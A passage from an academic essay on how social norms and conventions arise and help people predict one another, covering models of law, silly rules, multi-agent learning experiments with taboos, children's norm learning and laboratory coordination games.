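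### Knowing what others will punish

The villagers with the hats all agree on what counts as a bare head, but people often disagree about what counts as a violation. When they do, even a group that is willing to punish can fail to do so. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) modelled this problem in *What is Law?*, with two buyers, one seller and no courts or police.

Suppose a seller has two buyers and earns 4 from each honest sale. The seller can sometimes save 6 by cutting corners on one buyer's goods, and values next period's money at nine-tenths of today's. If only the cheated buyer refuses to buy next period, the seller gains 6 now and loses 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers refuse, the seller loses 7.2, so cheating is unprofitable. Hadfield and Weingast assume that costs and prices fall in the range where a boycott deters cheating only if both buyers join it.

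Each buyer has private standards. A manufacturer who keeps no stock may regard a delivery one day late as a serious breach, while another with a full warehouse would hardly notice. The second buyer cannot tell whether the first has a real grievance, and the seller cannot predict which shortcuts will cause trouble.

Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a public source of classifications, which they call a common logic. It might be a village's elders, a merchants' guild or a supreme court. It needs no power to enforce anything. In medieval Iceland, for instance, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules, and private individuals enforced them. The buyers in the model only need everyone to reach the same answer about whether a delivery was wrongful. Each buyer can then predict when the other will boycott the seller, and the seller can predict both.

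Buyers who agree on what counts as a wrong still need a reason to boycott over somebody else's late delivery. In the model, a buyer joins the boycott because, if she didn't, the seller and the other buyer would conclude that she no longer finds the common standard worth defending. They would then expect no more joint boycotts, and the seller would go back to cutting corners. Suppose that without deterrence the seller cheats each buyer one time in four. A buyer then averages 0.75 × 20 − 10 = 5 a period, compared with 10 under complete deterrence. Boycotting for one period costs her 5, but if it secures the extra 5 in every later period, that gain is worth 45 to her today. Even a standard that recognised only one in five of the wrongs she cares about would be worth defending, provided she can count on the other buyer to join in.

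Hadfield and Weingast derive familiar features of law from these requirements. The classifications have to be public, stable and general enough for people to predict how they will apply to new cases. They also have to cover the grievances of everyone whose help the boycott needs, but they don't have to cover anyone else's. If two members of an elite can deter the seller together, the standard can ignore wrongs done to a peasant and still be stable. This requirement limits the content of rules somewhat, but the limit has more to do with power than with fairness.

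The model is about law, which Hadfield and Weingast distinguish from social norms because an identifiable body deliberately sets the content of law. A village without elders or a lawspeaker faces the same difficulty and has to rely on precedent and salience, as the telephone users of Oberlin did. The proof also shows only that such a legal order could sustain itself, not how one arises. There is evidence that stating a rule matters as well as enforcing it. *Punish and Voice*, which combines simulations with laboratory data, found that communicating the norm raised cooperation and that material punishment then helped maintain that cooperation.

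### The Awá and their arrows

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) draws on a 2011 ethnography to describe how men make arrows among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil who now live on reservations. The men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. The arrows are between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, to suit the owner's height, and have only dark feathers. The men smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke except when they store them in the rafters. They carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season they took 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

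One Awá man makes his arrows 2.3 metres long and uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. To the Awá, bright feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors, and women use them to make the headbands and bracelets that men wear in rituals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the mockery as evidence that these practices are rules and not just habits. That seems right for length and colour. It is less clear for the smoking and the surplus arrows, since nobody in the account gets into trouble for carrying too few. The man's isolation is also hard to interpret, because a village might mock the arrows of someone it already disliked.

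Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if one person following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. This is a technical label, and they stress that such rules can mean a great deal to those who follow them. A rule against speeding is important in their sense, because other road users are safer when a driver obeys it. A rule that people must cover their heads in public is silly, because a bare head may offend people but leaves them no worse off materially. Boyd and Richerson's result already implies that a group could sustain silly rules, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether having them might make the group better off.

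### How silly rules could carry information

In their model, members of a group meet in pairs. In each meeting, one member is the potential victim of a third person who may break a rule, and the other is a bystander. Some members, called punishers, always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. The third person can tell whether the bystander is a punisher, and obeys the rule only if so. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the third person obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers lose a small amount in every meeting by showing that they are punishers.

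Members do not know what share of the group are punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. Any member can leave permanently and receive a payoff of 0 from then on. Ignoring costs, staying is worthwhile if more than half the group are punishers. Members therefore need to predict whether people in the group still enforce its rules.

The density of silly rules, *d*, is the probability that a silly rule governs a given meeting. In the model, silly meetings come on top of important ones instead of replacing them, so a group with more silly rules has more meetings in the same stretch of time. To keep the important ones equally valuable, the model adjusts the discount factor γ, the weight a member gives to the next meeting relative to this one. The adjusted factor is

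γ<sub>*d*</sub> = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and no silly rules, a member in effect looks 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 meetings ahead. If 80% of meetings involve silly rules (*d* = 0.8), the adjusted factor is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98, and she looks 50 meetings ahead. Ten of those 50 are important, the same number as before. She risks nothing in the other 40, but in each she sees whether somebody is willing to enforce a rule.

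If punishers lost nothing by showing themselves, more silly rules would always be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as *d*, the density of silly rules, approaches 1, a member loses nothing by starting out ignorant. She can watch for a while before deciding whether to stay, and learn almost everything she needs before anything important happens to her. At a density of 0.99, she might watch 10 meetings and expect a tenth of one to be important. At 0.9999, she could watch 100 and expect a hundredth of one.

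Since real enforcers do lose something by enforcing rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations, with 100 members in each group and 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. They began with stable groups in which 60% of members were punishers and everyone was confident of this, as if they had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. In these simulations, silly rules only did harm. When punishers lost 0.02 per meeting by showing that they were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members. This is because, at a density of 0.9, a punisher loses 0.02 ten times for every important meeting, or 0.2 in all, which equals a victim's average gain from an important meeting (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2).

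In the next case, a false alarm, the share of punishers stayed at 60%. Members still estimated it at 60%, but with as little confidence as if they had met only two people. A single meeting with a non-punisher would now lower their estimate to 40%, whereas before the alarm it would have lowered it only to 59%. In a group without silly rules, members gather their evidence in meetings that can hurt them, and a little bad luck can persuade them to leave a group that is working. When enforcement placed little burden on members, about three-quarters of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 important meetings per member, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they settled down.

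Finally, the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, low enough that members would have been better off leaving. Most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few important meetings per member, while groups with fewer silly rules lasted much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count fast collapse as a success because it frees people from a bad arrangement, but this depends on people having somewhere else to go. If a family cannot easily join another band, rapid and accurate news that nobody enforces the rules any more might only start a rush to break them.

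The model also assumes that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. A member who sees a neighbour scold someone for a bare head can then infer that the neighbour would also step in against a thief. This inference is less reliable among real people, because scolding a bare-headed teenager takes less courage than confronting a thief. In a village where people would scold but not confront thieves, enforcement of the dress code would make the village seem safer than it was.

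### Learning a useful taboo with the help of a useless one

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped the assumption that people already know how to recognise and punish violations. They trained neural networks that started by acting at random and adjusted their behaviour to earn more points. A later version appeared in *PNAS* in 2022, and researchers have since built tests of language models around silly rules.

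Eight learners at a time moved around a small grid, eating berries of 24 colours for 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, and from then on each berry earned the poisoned learner 1 point instead of 4. By then a learner had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to tell which one was responsible. Human cooks can face a similar difficulty. Some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize, usually without being able to say why. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a slow-developing disease that can kill.

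The learners could also fire a beam at one another, which cost the one firing it 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- With no taboo, firing the beam never earned anything.
- With a taboo on the poisonous berry, a learner that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others. Whoever then hit it with the beam received its 35 points, a profit of 15 after the cost of firing.
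- With an additional taboo on one harmless berry, eating either kind had this effect.

Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, while groups with one learned in stages. They stopped firing at learners that had done nothing wrong, then became good at hitting those that had changed colour, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry. The berry could not become worth avoiding until the other learners had learned to punish reliably.

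The extra taboo led to more violations and more punishment early on. But groups with it then learned faster and ended up eating fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with a single taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also spent less time poisoned. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into firing at innocent learners, losing the group 55 points each time, but no group with both taboos did.

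The second taboo probably helps by providing more practice in punishment. Spotting and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, and a second taboo creates more offenders. In the earlier model, by contrast, people already knew how to punish, and silly rules helped them find out whether others would. The second taboo tended to help more when the grid was more crowded and when the poison was harder to identify, which is consistent with the practice explanation, though neither trend was smooth.

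Avoiding poison did not always raise a group's total score, because each successful punishment still lowered that total by 20 points. Groups with the extra taboo scored significantly higher in total only in the middle of training, most clearly in the third and fourth tenths. After that, the taboo brought no clear gain.

### Cheap rules and visible sanctions

Both sets of simulations depend on conditions that human groups may not meet. One is that silly rules place little burden on the group. The Awá spend much of their four hours a day making arrows they will never shoot, and a model in which costs of 0.02 can destroy a group does not obviously predict such a custom. Rules about greetings or the colour of feathers fit the model better.

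People also have to see the enforcement. In one model, bystanders announce that they will punish. In Köster and colleagues' model, offenders change colour and punishers receive a reward, which avoids the second-order free-rider problem. Real people often punish someone by criticising them behind their back or not inviting them to things. A newcomer may not notice this, in which case she learns nothing from the silly rule.

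The neural networks also had to learn from points alone, while a human child can hear from her grandmother that a berry is forbidden, so practice at punishing might matter much less to her. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the taboos and did not show how a group would come to have them. They also accept that arbitrary taboos may have other explanations, such as marking who belongs to the group. The simulations therefore show that silly rules can help a group of learners under certain conditions, but why the Awá avoid bright feathers is still an open question.

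If the information account is right, silly rules should be most useful where people are unsure whether others will enforce the rules that matter, for instance where strangers often arrive or membership keeps changing. They should mostly be a burden in groups whose members have all known each other since childhood. Researchers could check this prediction against human societies.

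## How people learn norms and use them to predict each other

The simulated berry-eaters needed long training to learn a taboo on a single berry, whereas a child may infer a rule from watching an adult once. For norms to help strangers predict one another, people have to learn them from little evidence, follow them fairly reliably and respond predictably to violations. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what in the mind makes this possible.

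### Children who correct a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught German children invented games. In one, called "daxing", an adult used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. A puppet then said it was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult had presented both actions as equally acceptable, and the puppet said only that it was going to show the child something.

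The 24 three-year-olds often objected when tilting was a mistake ("It does not go like this!") and rarely when it wasn't. The 24 two-year-olds showed a similar but less explicit pattern, with commands such as "Take the stick!" In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game that used building blocks, and then Max simply built with the blocks. The children protested far more if he had said he wanted to play the game than if he had said he would rather build. His action was the same in both cases, so the children were using his announcement to work out which rule applied to him, much as a traveller who sees a counter and a row of people works out that she should queue.

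*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules defining a game are not social norms. In the made-up game of daxing, someone who tilts the board is arguably not playing the game at all, but someone who jumps the queue at a café is still buying coffee. The paper also points out that the norms in children's everyday play are much more negotiable.

Protest is also an imperfect measure of what children notice. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, only 16 of 46 children aged three to six spoke up when an adult did something wrong, but 17 of the 30 silent children looked uneasy or angry. Children who object to a puppet do not always conform themselves. At a pretend tea party in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half gave up their favourite items only 28% of the time when they heard what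 people "always" use, and even less often when the other person stated a preference.

Children also copy actions that serve no purpose, which psychologists call overimitation. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box, using some unnecessary steps. When the box was transparent and these steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them but the children still copied them. Ben Kenward reported in 2012 that most of 48 three- and five-year-olds protested when a puppet left out a useless step. They did so even if the puppet had already reached the goal, so they are unlikely to have thought the step was needed to make the box work.

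Children may need very little evidence to learn a norm. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes experiments in which toddlers saw one adult move an object once, and then often intervened when a puppet moved it differently. Learning this quickly would let a newcomer predict people after a few observations. But it works only if most of what adults do is typical of the group, because a child who mistakes one adult's whim for a rule will expect everyone else to follow it.

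### An evolved norm psychology

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people are born with mental mechanisms specialised for norms. One mechanism detects signs that a norm exists, infers what it requires and stores it in a kind of database. Another uses the database to spot violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish violators as ends in themselves. The mechanisms are the same everywhere, but each child fills the database with local rules.

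Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich gave this idea an evolutionary explanation in 2011. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, place it within the theory of cultural group selection. On this theory, if groups with cooperative norms do better, selection favours genes that make people readily adopt their group's norms.

If this is right, norms help people predict each other because members of a group store much the same rules and want to follow them even when nobody is watching. That motivation would provide the commitment to norms that Gintis had to assume to keep his police officers honest.

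Heyes argues that the evidence for a specialised, innate mechanism for norms can be explained without one. That evidence is that every known society has norms, that norms affect survival and reproduction, that children respond to them early, and that people follow them with nothing to gain, as when they tip in a restaurant they will never visit again. Norms may be universal because societies that face similar problems find similar solutions. Their importance doesn't show that they have an innate mechanism, since reading also matters a great deal and is far too recent to have one. Children's early response to norms is evidence of innateness only if they have not yet had the chance to learn, and adults constantly reveal their attitudes in passing remarks and emotional reactions.

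Heyes cites evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, with comments such as "that's not allowed". Adults who learned about an invented hunting tool judged its normal length partly by which lengths were good for hunting and partly by which were common. Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations is therefore clearer in theory than in people's thinking. A mechanism dedicated to learning what a group requires should not be so easily influenced by what the group's members happen to do.

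Defenders of an innate mechanism could reply that in small ancestral groups, most of what people usually did was also required of them. Heyes accepts that this is possible but wants evidence that such conditions existed. Disapproval is also much less burdensome than punishment, which may be why adults in the experiment mentioned earlier punished defectors but not people who only departed from the majority.

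### Learning norms without a special mechanism

Heyes's alternative begins with forms of learning that humans share with many animals. A toddler gives away a toy, gets a hug and becomes more likely to give again. She can also learn this by watching another child get a hug for sharing. Heyes suggests that Victorian children may have learned to stand when an adult entered because it earned them smiles and attention. With repetition, standing became a habit, and doing it at the right moment came to feel pleasant in itself. On this account, people can come to follow a norm for its own sake without an innate motive to do so.

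Enforcement can start just as simply. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events usually cause an unpleasant state of arousal. A child who sees a puppet do something unexpected feels bad and becomes unfriendly towards it. The unfriendliness in effect punishes the puppet, even if the child is not trying to teach it anything and does not know there is a rule.

If people are unfriendly towards those who surprise them, the predictability a norm creates helps to enforce it, even if nobody values the norm for that reason. That would be a reason to call prediction a function of norms and not just a useful effect. The evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of familiarity, and from experiments in which people angered by unrelated videos punished more and donated less than happy people did. The same mechanism would also protect any familiar practice, including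 a harmful one.

Heyes argues that rules in the full sense come later, in middle childhood, when children increasingly think about what others expect of them and learn from conversation to reason about what is allowed or required. She calls this ability a cognitive gadget, a way of thinking that people learn from their culture, as they learn to read. Children whose parents use more modal verbs, the class that includes "must" and "should", also use more of them. At three, Chinese children start to favour people who have helped others, and German children do so at five. Both findings fit her account, but the first is only weak evidence because parents and children also share genes.

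### What a person like me would do

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) begin with adults who already know their culture. They propose that part of the brain works like a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. In their account, a person takes in the situation, recalls relevant memories and completes the pattern as if answering the question "What would someone like me do here?", though they need not literally ask it.

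In one example, Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she likes apples, so the likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have a similar effect, but in many more situations. She does not need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network already stores that as general knowledge.

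Leibo and colleagues use the same distinction to separate two kinds of norm. Explicit norms, such as laws, can be put into words, and they affect behaviour when a person calls them to mind. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, are hard to state, and repetition has built them into the network. An explicit norm can become implicit with enough practice. This would explain why people still behave appropriately when distracted, because another task can interrupt the steps of reasoning from an explicit rule, while an implicit norm produces a response almost at once. It would also explain why arguments often fail to change ingrained norms.

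Alice decides how to act by predicting what Alice would do. Leibo and colleagues assume that adults who share a language and culture fill in what comes next in familiar situations in nearly the same way. If so, Alice can predict a stranger's behaviour by asking what a person in his role would do. She can also learn from sanctions aimed at other people. When a friend tells her that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, Alice learns what people expect of someone in that office, even though the remark does not punish the prime minister.

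The shared network plays much the same role as Gintis's common prior and leaves a similar gap in the explanation. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory explains less about how culture began or how children acquire it.

They mainly criticise rational-choice theory, in which people choose whatever brings them the highest payoff. They include Lewis's account of conventions, Hadfield and Weingast's model of law and even the berry-eating networks, which Leibo helped to design. In all of these, a modeller has to set the payoffs in advance, and small changes to the numbers can reverse the result. For instance, the ownership rule broke down when the carcass was worth 10 to a starving hunter instead of 4. Such models also do not explain where people's tastes come from.

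Leibo and colleagues treat weighing consequences as itself a norm, which economists and managers enforce on one another. They cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The bows worked well, but their makers did not know some of the design's trade-offs, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

They conclude that their theory is simpler because pattern completion can do everything that maximising a payoff was supposed to do. I would judge its simplicity differently, because the single mechanism already contains an entire culture. The theory also explains the effects of incentives as completed patterns, which makes it hard to think of behaviour that would count against it. And payoffs still seem useful for explaining why some precedents disappear. Hunters who keep getting injured under a rule presumably have a reason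 to abandon it, however many precedents support it.

### Predicting people without reading their minds

The same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. A man walking towards a café counter may want to buy coffee, ask for directions or steal from the till. This is a problem for the common view that people predict one another by working out what others believe and want. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argued in *Mindshaping* (2013) that people cope with it because imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms have already made them similar. The philosopher Victoria McGeer stresses that people also regulate themselves so that others can understand them. Someone who tells a friend she will arrive at noon gives him evidence about her intentions, and then makes an effort to arrive at noon, which makes the prediction come true.

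On this view, a customer in a queue can use the norm to predict that the man ahead of her will order when he reaches the counter, without knowing his mood or what he thinks of queues. She can ignore most of what is in his mind. This saves the most effort with strangers, whose motives are hardest to guess.

Some cross-cultural evidence that Heyes cites is consistent with this. A classic test asks children where a person will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Japanese children are more likely than European and North American children to explain their answer by rules and circumstances instead of what the person thinks. On Nguna, an island in Vanuatu, 38% of children aged 12 to 14 failed the test, which American children typically pass at four or five. These older children can probably predict their neighbours' behaviour, so the result may reflect the unfamiliarity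 of the test more than how they predict people.

People who share norms still sometimes need to work out what others are thinking. Someone who knew only the Ik's norm of reciprocity would not have expected them to mend their roofs at night. Teaching may also require a sense of what the learner has misunderstood. Mindshaping probably reduces the guesswork, so people think about motives mainly when somebody does something odd.

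It also raises the question of why people stay predictable. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, base an answer on the energy that brains use to process information. They propose that conforming helps people regulate how predictable their social surroundings are, and that a feeling of obligation comes from anticipating uncertainty. If Ann does what Ben expects, he will probably respond in a familiar way, but if she doesn't, she has little idea what he will do next. So Ann keeps herself predictable to Ben partly so that she can predict him. Heyes's mechanism explains why people react badly to surprises, and this one adds an explanation of why they avoid causing them.

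Theriault-Brown's later essay, *Our brains use morality to save energy*, extends the idea to extreme self-sacrifice, though a motive to save energy would have to be very strong to explain it. Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, discuss how such a motive could help create social order, but also describe it as intrinsically fragile. One weakness is that Ann could avoid uncertainty just as well by staying at home. People also feel obliged to keep promises to the dead, even though there is no uncertainty about how the dead will react.

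### Which norms came first?

Mueller writes in *Coordination in Social Learning* that researchers broadly agree that humans first became good at learning from one another, which let knowledge and techniques accumulate over generations. In this account, norms existed but became important only later, mainly to prevent free-riding as groups grew and cooperation became more demanding.

Mueller adds that learning from others already required norms of coordination. Much of what early humans had to learn was too complex for one person to discover, and often nobody could tell which part of a technique made it work. Suppose a mother teaches her son to make a stone tool by approving or disapproving of his attempts. They need a shared standard for doing it properly, and the group has to settle who learns from whom, and when. Neither mother nor son gains by cheating, so they face a coordination problem.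 If Mueller is right, norms helped people coordinate before they did much to restrain selfishness.

Mueller admits that the argument is partly speculative. Even if teaching would benefit from a shared standard, early humans may not have had one. The boy might just have copied whatever his mother did.

Kido and Takezawa simulate groups of 16 that repeatedly face a social dilemma. Each member weighs material gain against the motives to do what the group approves of and to do what most members do. The strength of these motives can evolve over 30,000 generations. When members start out almost entirely selfish, the motive to follow the majority never becomes important, and the motive to do what the group approves of evolves mainly if the group approves of punishing defectors. Strong approval of cooperation can backfire, and in one setting only about 3% of members cooperated.

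The result changes if members already have a moderate tendency to follow the majority, which might have evolved because copying common behaviour is useful in a changing environment. Cooperation can then rest on conformity as well as punishment. A tendency that evolved for other reasons could therefore have later helped to restrain selfishness, but the simulation cannot show that this happened, because Kido and Takezawa gave members the tendency at the start.

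### Do other animals have norms?

Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, think Heyes faces a dilemma. If simple learning is enough for compliance and enforcement, as she claims, a great many species may have norms. Female fruit flies that watch others mate, for example, come to prefer males of the same colour as those they saw mating, and these preferences spread as local traditions. But if norms require talk about what is appropriate, the definition excludes other animals.

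The evidence for social norms in chimpanzees is mixed. At Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia, chimpanzees copied a high-ranking female who put grass in her ear. There is much less evidence that chimpanzees enforce norms. In one experiment, they looked longer at videos of strangers killing an infant than at videos of aggression towards adults, but only one became visibly agitated.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) compares species by how widely a norm applies, how far individuals follow it for its own sake and how strongly they correct violations. Female chimpanzees that move to a new group adopt its way of cracking nuts, but they may just be copying influential members. Chimpanzees retaliate against those that steal their food, but good evidence that they punish offences against others is hard to find.

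A newcomer who adopts the nut-crackers' local technique becomes easier to predict, although nobody seems to demand it of her. Copying alone can therefore produce a pattern that others can use to predict behaviour. Human enforcement may add predictability in situations where people would rather do something else.

### Telling the accounts apart

The puppet studies could test fairly directly whether children protest because they are surprised or because they are applying a rule that a specialised mechanism has inferred. Heyes suggests letting children see the "wrong" action as often as the "right" one before the puppet arrives. If surprise explains their protests, they should then protest less. They should even protest when the puppet copies an adult if an experimenter has previously rewarded them for doing the opposite of what the adult does. Neither change should make much difference if children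 are applying an inferred rule.

Pattern completion is harder to test against Heyes's account. Researchers could tell people that they are now hosts instead of guests, without changing what they have seen or been rewarded for. Leibo and colleagues would expect behaviour to change at once, whereas simple reward learning would need new experience. But Heyes also thinks that older children and adults can reason about roles, so only very young children would provide a clear test. The theory of Leibo and colleagues does not cover children that young, so the two accounts may mostly describe different stages of life. To test the account of Theriault and colleagues, researchers could compare people who know exactly how others will react to a violation with people who don't. On their account, the second group should feel more obliged to conform, even if the likely reaction is no harsher.

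Metanorms are informal rules about how to respond when someone breaks a norm, and they differ between countries. Canadians and Americans generally consider it more appropriate to do nothing than to punish, while in 26 of 57 countries in one survey, people considered verbal confrontation the most appropriate response. In an experiment on how people learn metanorms, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*) asked 314 adults in Quebec, nearly all women, how they would respond to 17 violations, such as swearing at a daycare centre. On average, they chose to do nothing 73% of the time, gossip 12%, confront the person 10% and avoid the person in future 5%.

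Participants then read about 22 new violations. For each one, they guessed how an earlier participant had responded, and then saw the answer. The experimenters had selected the answers so that, for each participant, 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment (gossip, avoidance or confrontation). When participants returned to the original 17 violations, they chose that punishment more often than before. They had not seen anyone else respond to those violations, so they had no answers to copy. They seem to have learned something more general about how people around them punish.

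This is relevant to the problem of the lone punisher, who needs to know whether others will join in and what kind of response they will accept. However, the participants only said what they would do, and some may have guessed what the experimenters were looking for. The result also fits all three accounts, since a specialised mechanism, a record of which responses are common and pattern completion could each produce the shift. Varying whose answers people see would be more informative, because someone who only keeps track of common responses should learn as readily from outsiders as from members of their own group.

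## Laboratory experiments on conventions and rule-following

The adults in Quebec only said how they would respond to a violation, whereas in most experiments on coordination, people earn money based on what they and a stranger do. These experiments leave out nearly everything that surrounds a norm in ordinary life. This makes it easier to see what effect a single cause can have, but not how much that cause matters outside the laboratory.

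### Matching a stranger

Schelling asked people his questions about coins and meeting places informally, without a comparison group, so he could not tell whether they chose heads to match someone or because heads comes to mind first. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated these two explanations by giving the same questions to two groups. One group could write whatever they liked, and the other tried to write the same answer as an unseen partner.

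People who were trying to match each other's answers agreed more often than those with a free choice, and sometimes on a different answer. When asked for a positive number, people with a free choice most often wrote 7, while those trying to match most often wrote 1. Someone who only predicted what people usually write would also have written 7. The people who wrote 1 seem to have looked for an answer that others trying to match would also find, and 1 stands out because it comes first.

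Labels help people coordinate much less when their interests diverge. In 2008 Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found that a label that helped people choose the same option when payoffs were equal could stop working when each option paid one player slightly more than the other. People may therefore find it easier to use salience to settle which side of the road to drive on than who gets a carcass.

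### Failing to coordinate without a conflict of interest

People who all want the same outcome can still fail to reach it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which each member of a group picks an effort level from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest level picked. Similarly, the slowest worker on a production line sets the speed of the whole line.

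Suppose each player in a group chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. Each gets 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. If everyone picks 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone picks 1, each earns 70 cents. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns only 10 cents. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, whichever level it is. MobLab, which runs classroom versions of such games, points out in a teaching note that the equilibrium that is best for everyone is also the riskiest.

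Van Huyck and colleagues had groups of about 15 play a coordination game repeatedly. Many players started with high choices, but the lowest choice reduced everyone's earnings, and within a few rounds the groups' choices fell towards the minimum, though nobody had anything to gain from this. Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that players in these experiments were uncertain only about one another's choices.

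A player choosing between 7 and 1 should pick 7 only if the chance that all the others will pick 7 is above one half. She therefore has to be more than 50% sure of a single partner, but more than 95% sure of each of 14 others who choose independently, because 0.95 to the 14th power is about 0.49. Consistent with this, pairs who kept playing together mostly reached the top level.

A norm of full effort could presumably help such a group without changing anybody's payoffs, since the players lack only confidence in one another. The experiment showed that groups need help coordinating, but it did not test whether a norm would provide it. Changing the incentives does help. Groups coordinated better when experimenters made two of them compete and paid only the one with the higher minimum effort, and also when the winners received a flat bonus.

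The norms that players bring with them can also keep them from settling on an efficient convention. American students whose interests align usually settle on one quickly when they play repeatedly in small groups. Ideas for India's *Learning to cooperate in a culture of honour* (2019) describes a repeated stag hunt among men in rural Uttar Pradesh, in which a player who went for the stag alone took a loss. Most low-caste pairs settled on the efficient convention, but most high-caste pairs did not. The researchers attribute this difference to high-caste men being more likely to see such a loss as an insult and retaliate.

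### Becoming predictable on purpose

People who have no norm to rely on can still make themselves easier to predict. In *Communication and action predictability*, Woźniak and Knoblich (2022) had 20 pairs play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players tried to pick the same object. The players could not see or speak to each other. On every trial, the computer blocked one of the three objects for each player, separately and at random, so nobody could choose the same object every time.

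The best plan is for both players to have the same first choice and the same second choice. If both take rock whenever they can and paper otherwise, both choose rock in 4/9 of trials and paper in 1/9, so they match in 5/9 of trials, compared with 1/3 by chance. Thirty of the 40 players said they had used some version of this plan, though many were inconsistent about the second choice.

The same pairs played a competitive version, in which one player tried to match and the other tried to beat the first. Choices were more regular when the players were cooperating, and players with more regular choices tended to win more often. In a later experiment, pairs could talk freely and did not try to be predictable. This fits Hawkins and colleagues' suggestion that strong norms arise where people cannot easily work things out on the spot.

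### Conventions that nobody planned

Young's model implied that a whole population could reach a convention through encounters between pairs alone. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested a similar idea with people recruited online. In each round, two players saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if not, although nobody's balance could fall below zero. They then saw each other's answers and moved on to another partner. They did not know how many people were playing, and agreement across the group earned them nothing extra.

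Centola and Baronchelli varied who could meet whom. In some groups of 24, players had places on a ring and met only their four nearest neighbours. In others, each player had four partners chosen at random from the group. In the rest, any player could meet any other.

Players arranged in a ring began matching quickly, and in some groups half of all attempts matched by the fourth round. But after 25 rounds the average match rate was still below 75%, because small clusters had each settled on a name and their members had little reason to change it. Groups with scattered partners ended up much the same, and in both arrangements the most popular name reached only about a third of players on average. Where anyone could meet anyone, early matches were rarer because partners seldom met twice. But no cluster could hold on to its own name, and one name spread to everybody between rounds 20 and 22.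 Groups of 48 showed the same patterns, as did one freely mixing group of 96, which took about as long to agree as the small groups.

By the end of the experiment, players in the mixed groups were giving the same name as people they had never met. In a survey afterwards, all respondents knew the group's name for the face, but not how many others were using it. The players had seen only their own encounters, which supports Binmore's view that a convention does not require common knowledge, at least in the strict sense that depends on a public event.

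The result also bears on the disagreement between Skyrms and Sugden over whether chance or salience selects a convention. Players proposed more names than there were people in the group, and the outcome was the same when they had to choose from ten names in random order, so no single name seems to have stood out from the start. But the instructions had already removed the difficulty that worried Sugden. Everyone knew that a solution would be a name for the face, whereas newcomers to Oberlin had to discover for themselves which features of a call mattered.

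Thirty rounds is also a short time. The clusters might have merged if the players had carried on, much as regional words sometimes do.

### How a minority overturns a convention

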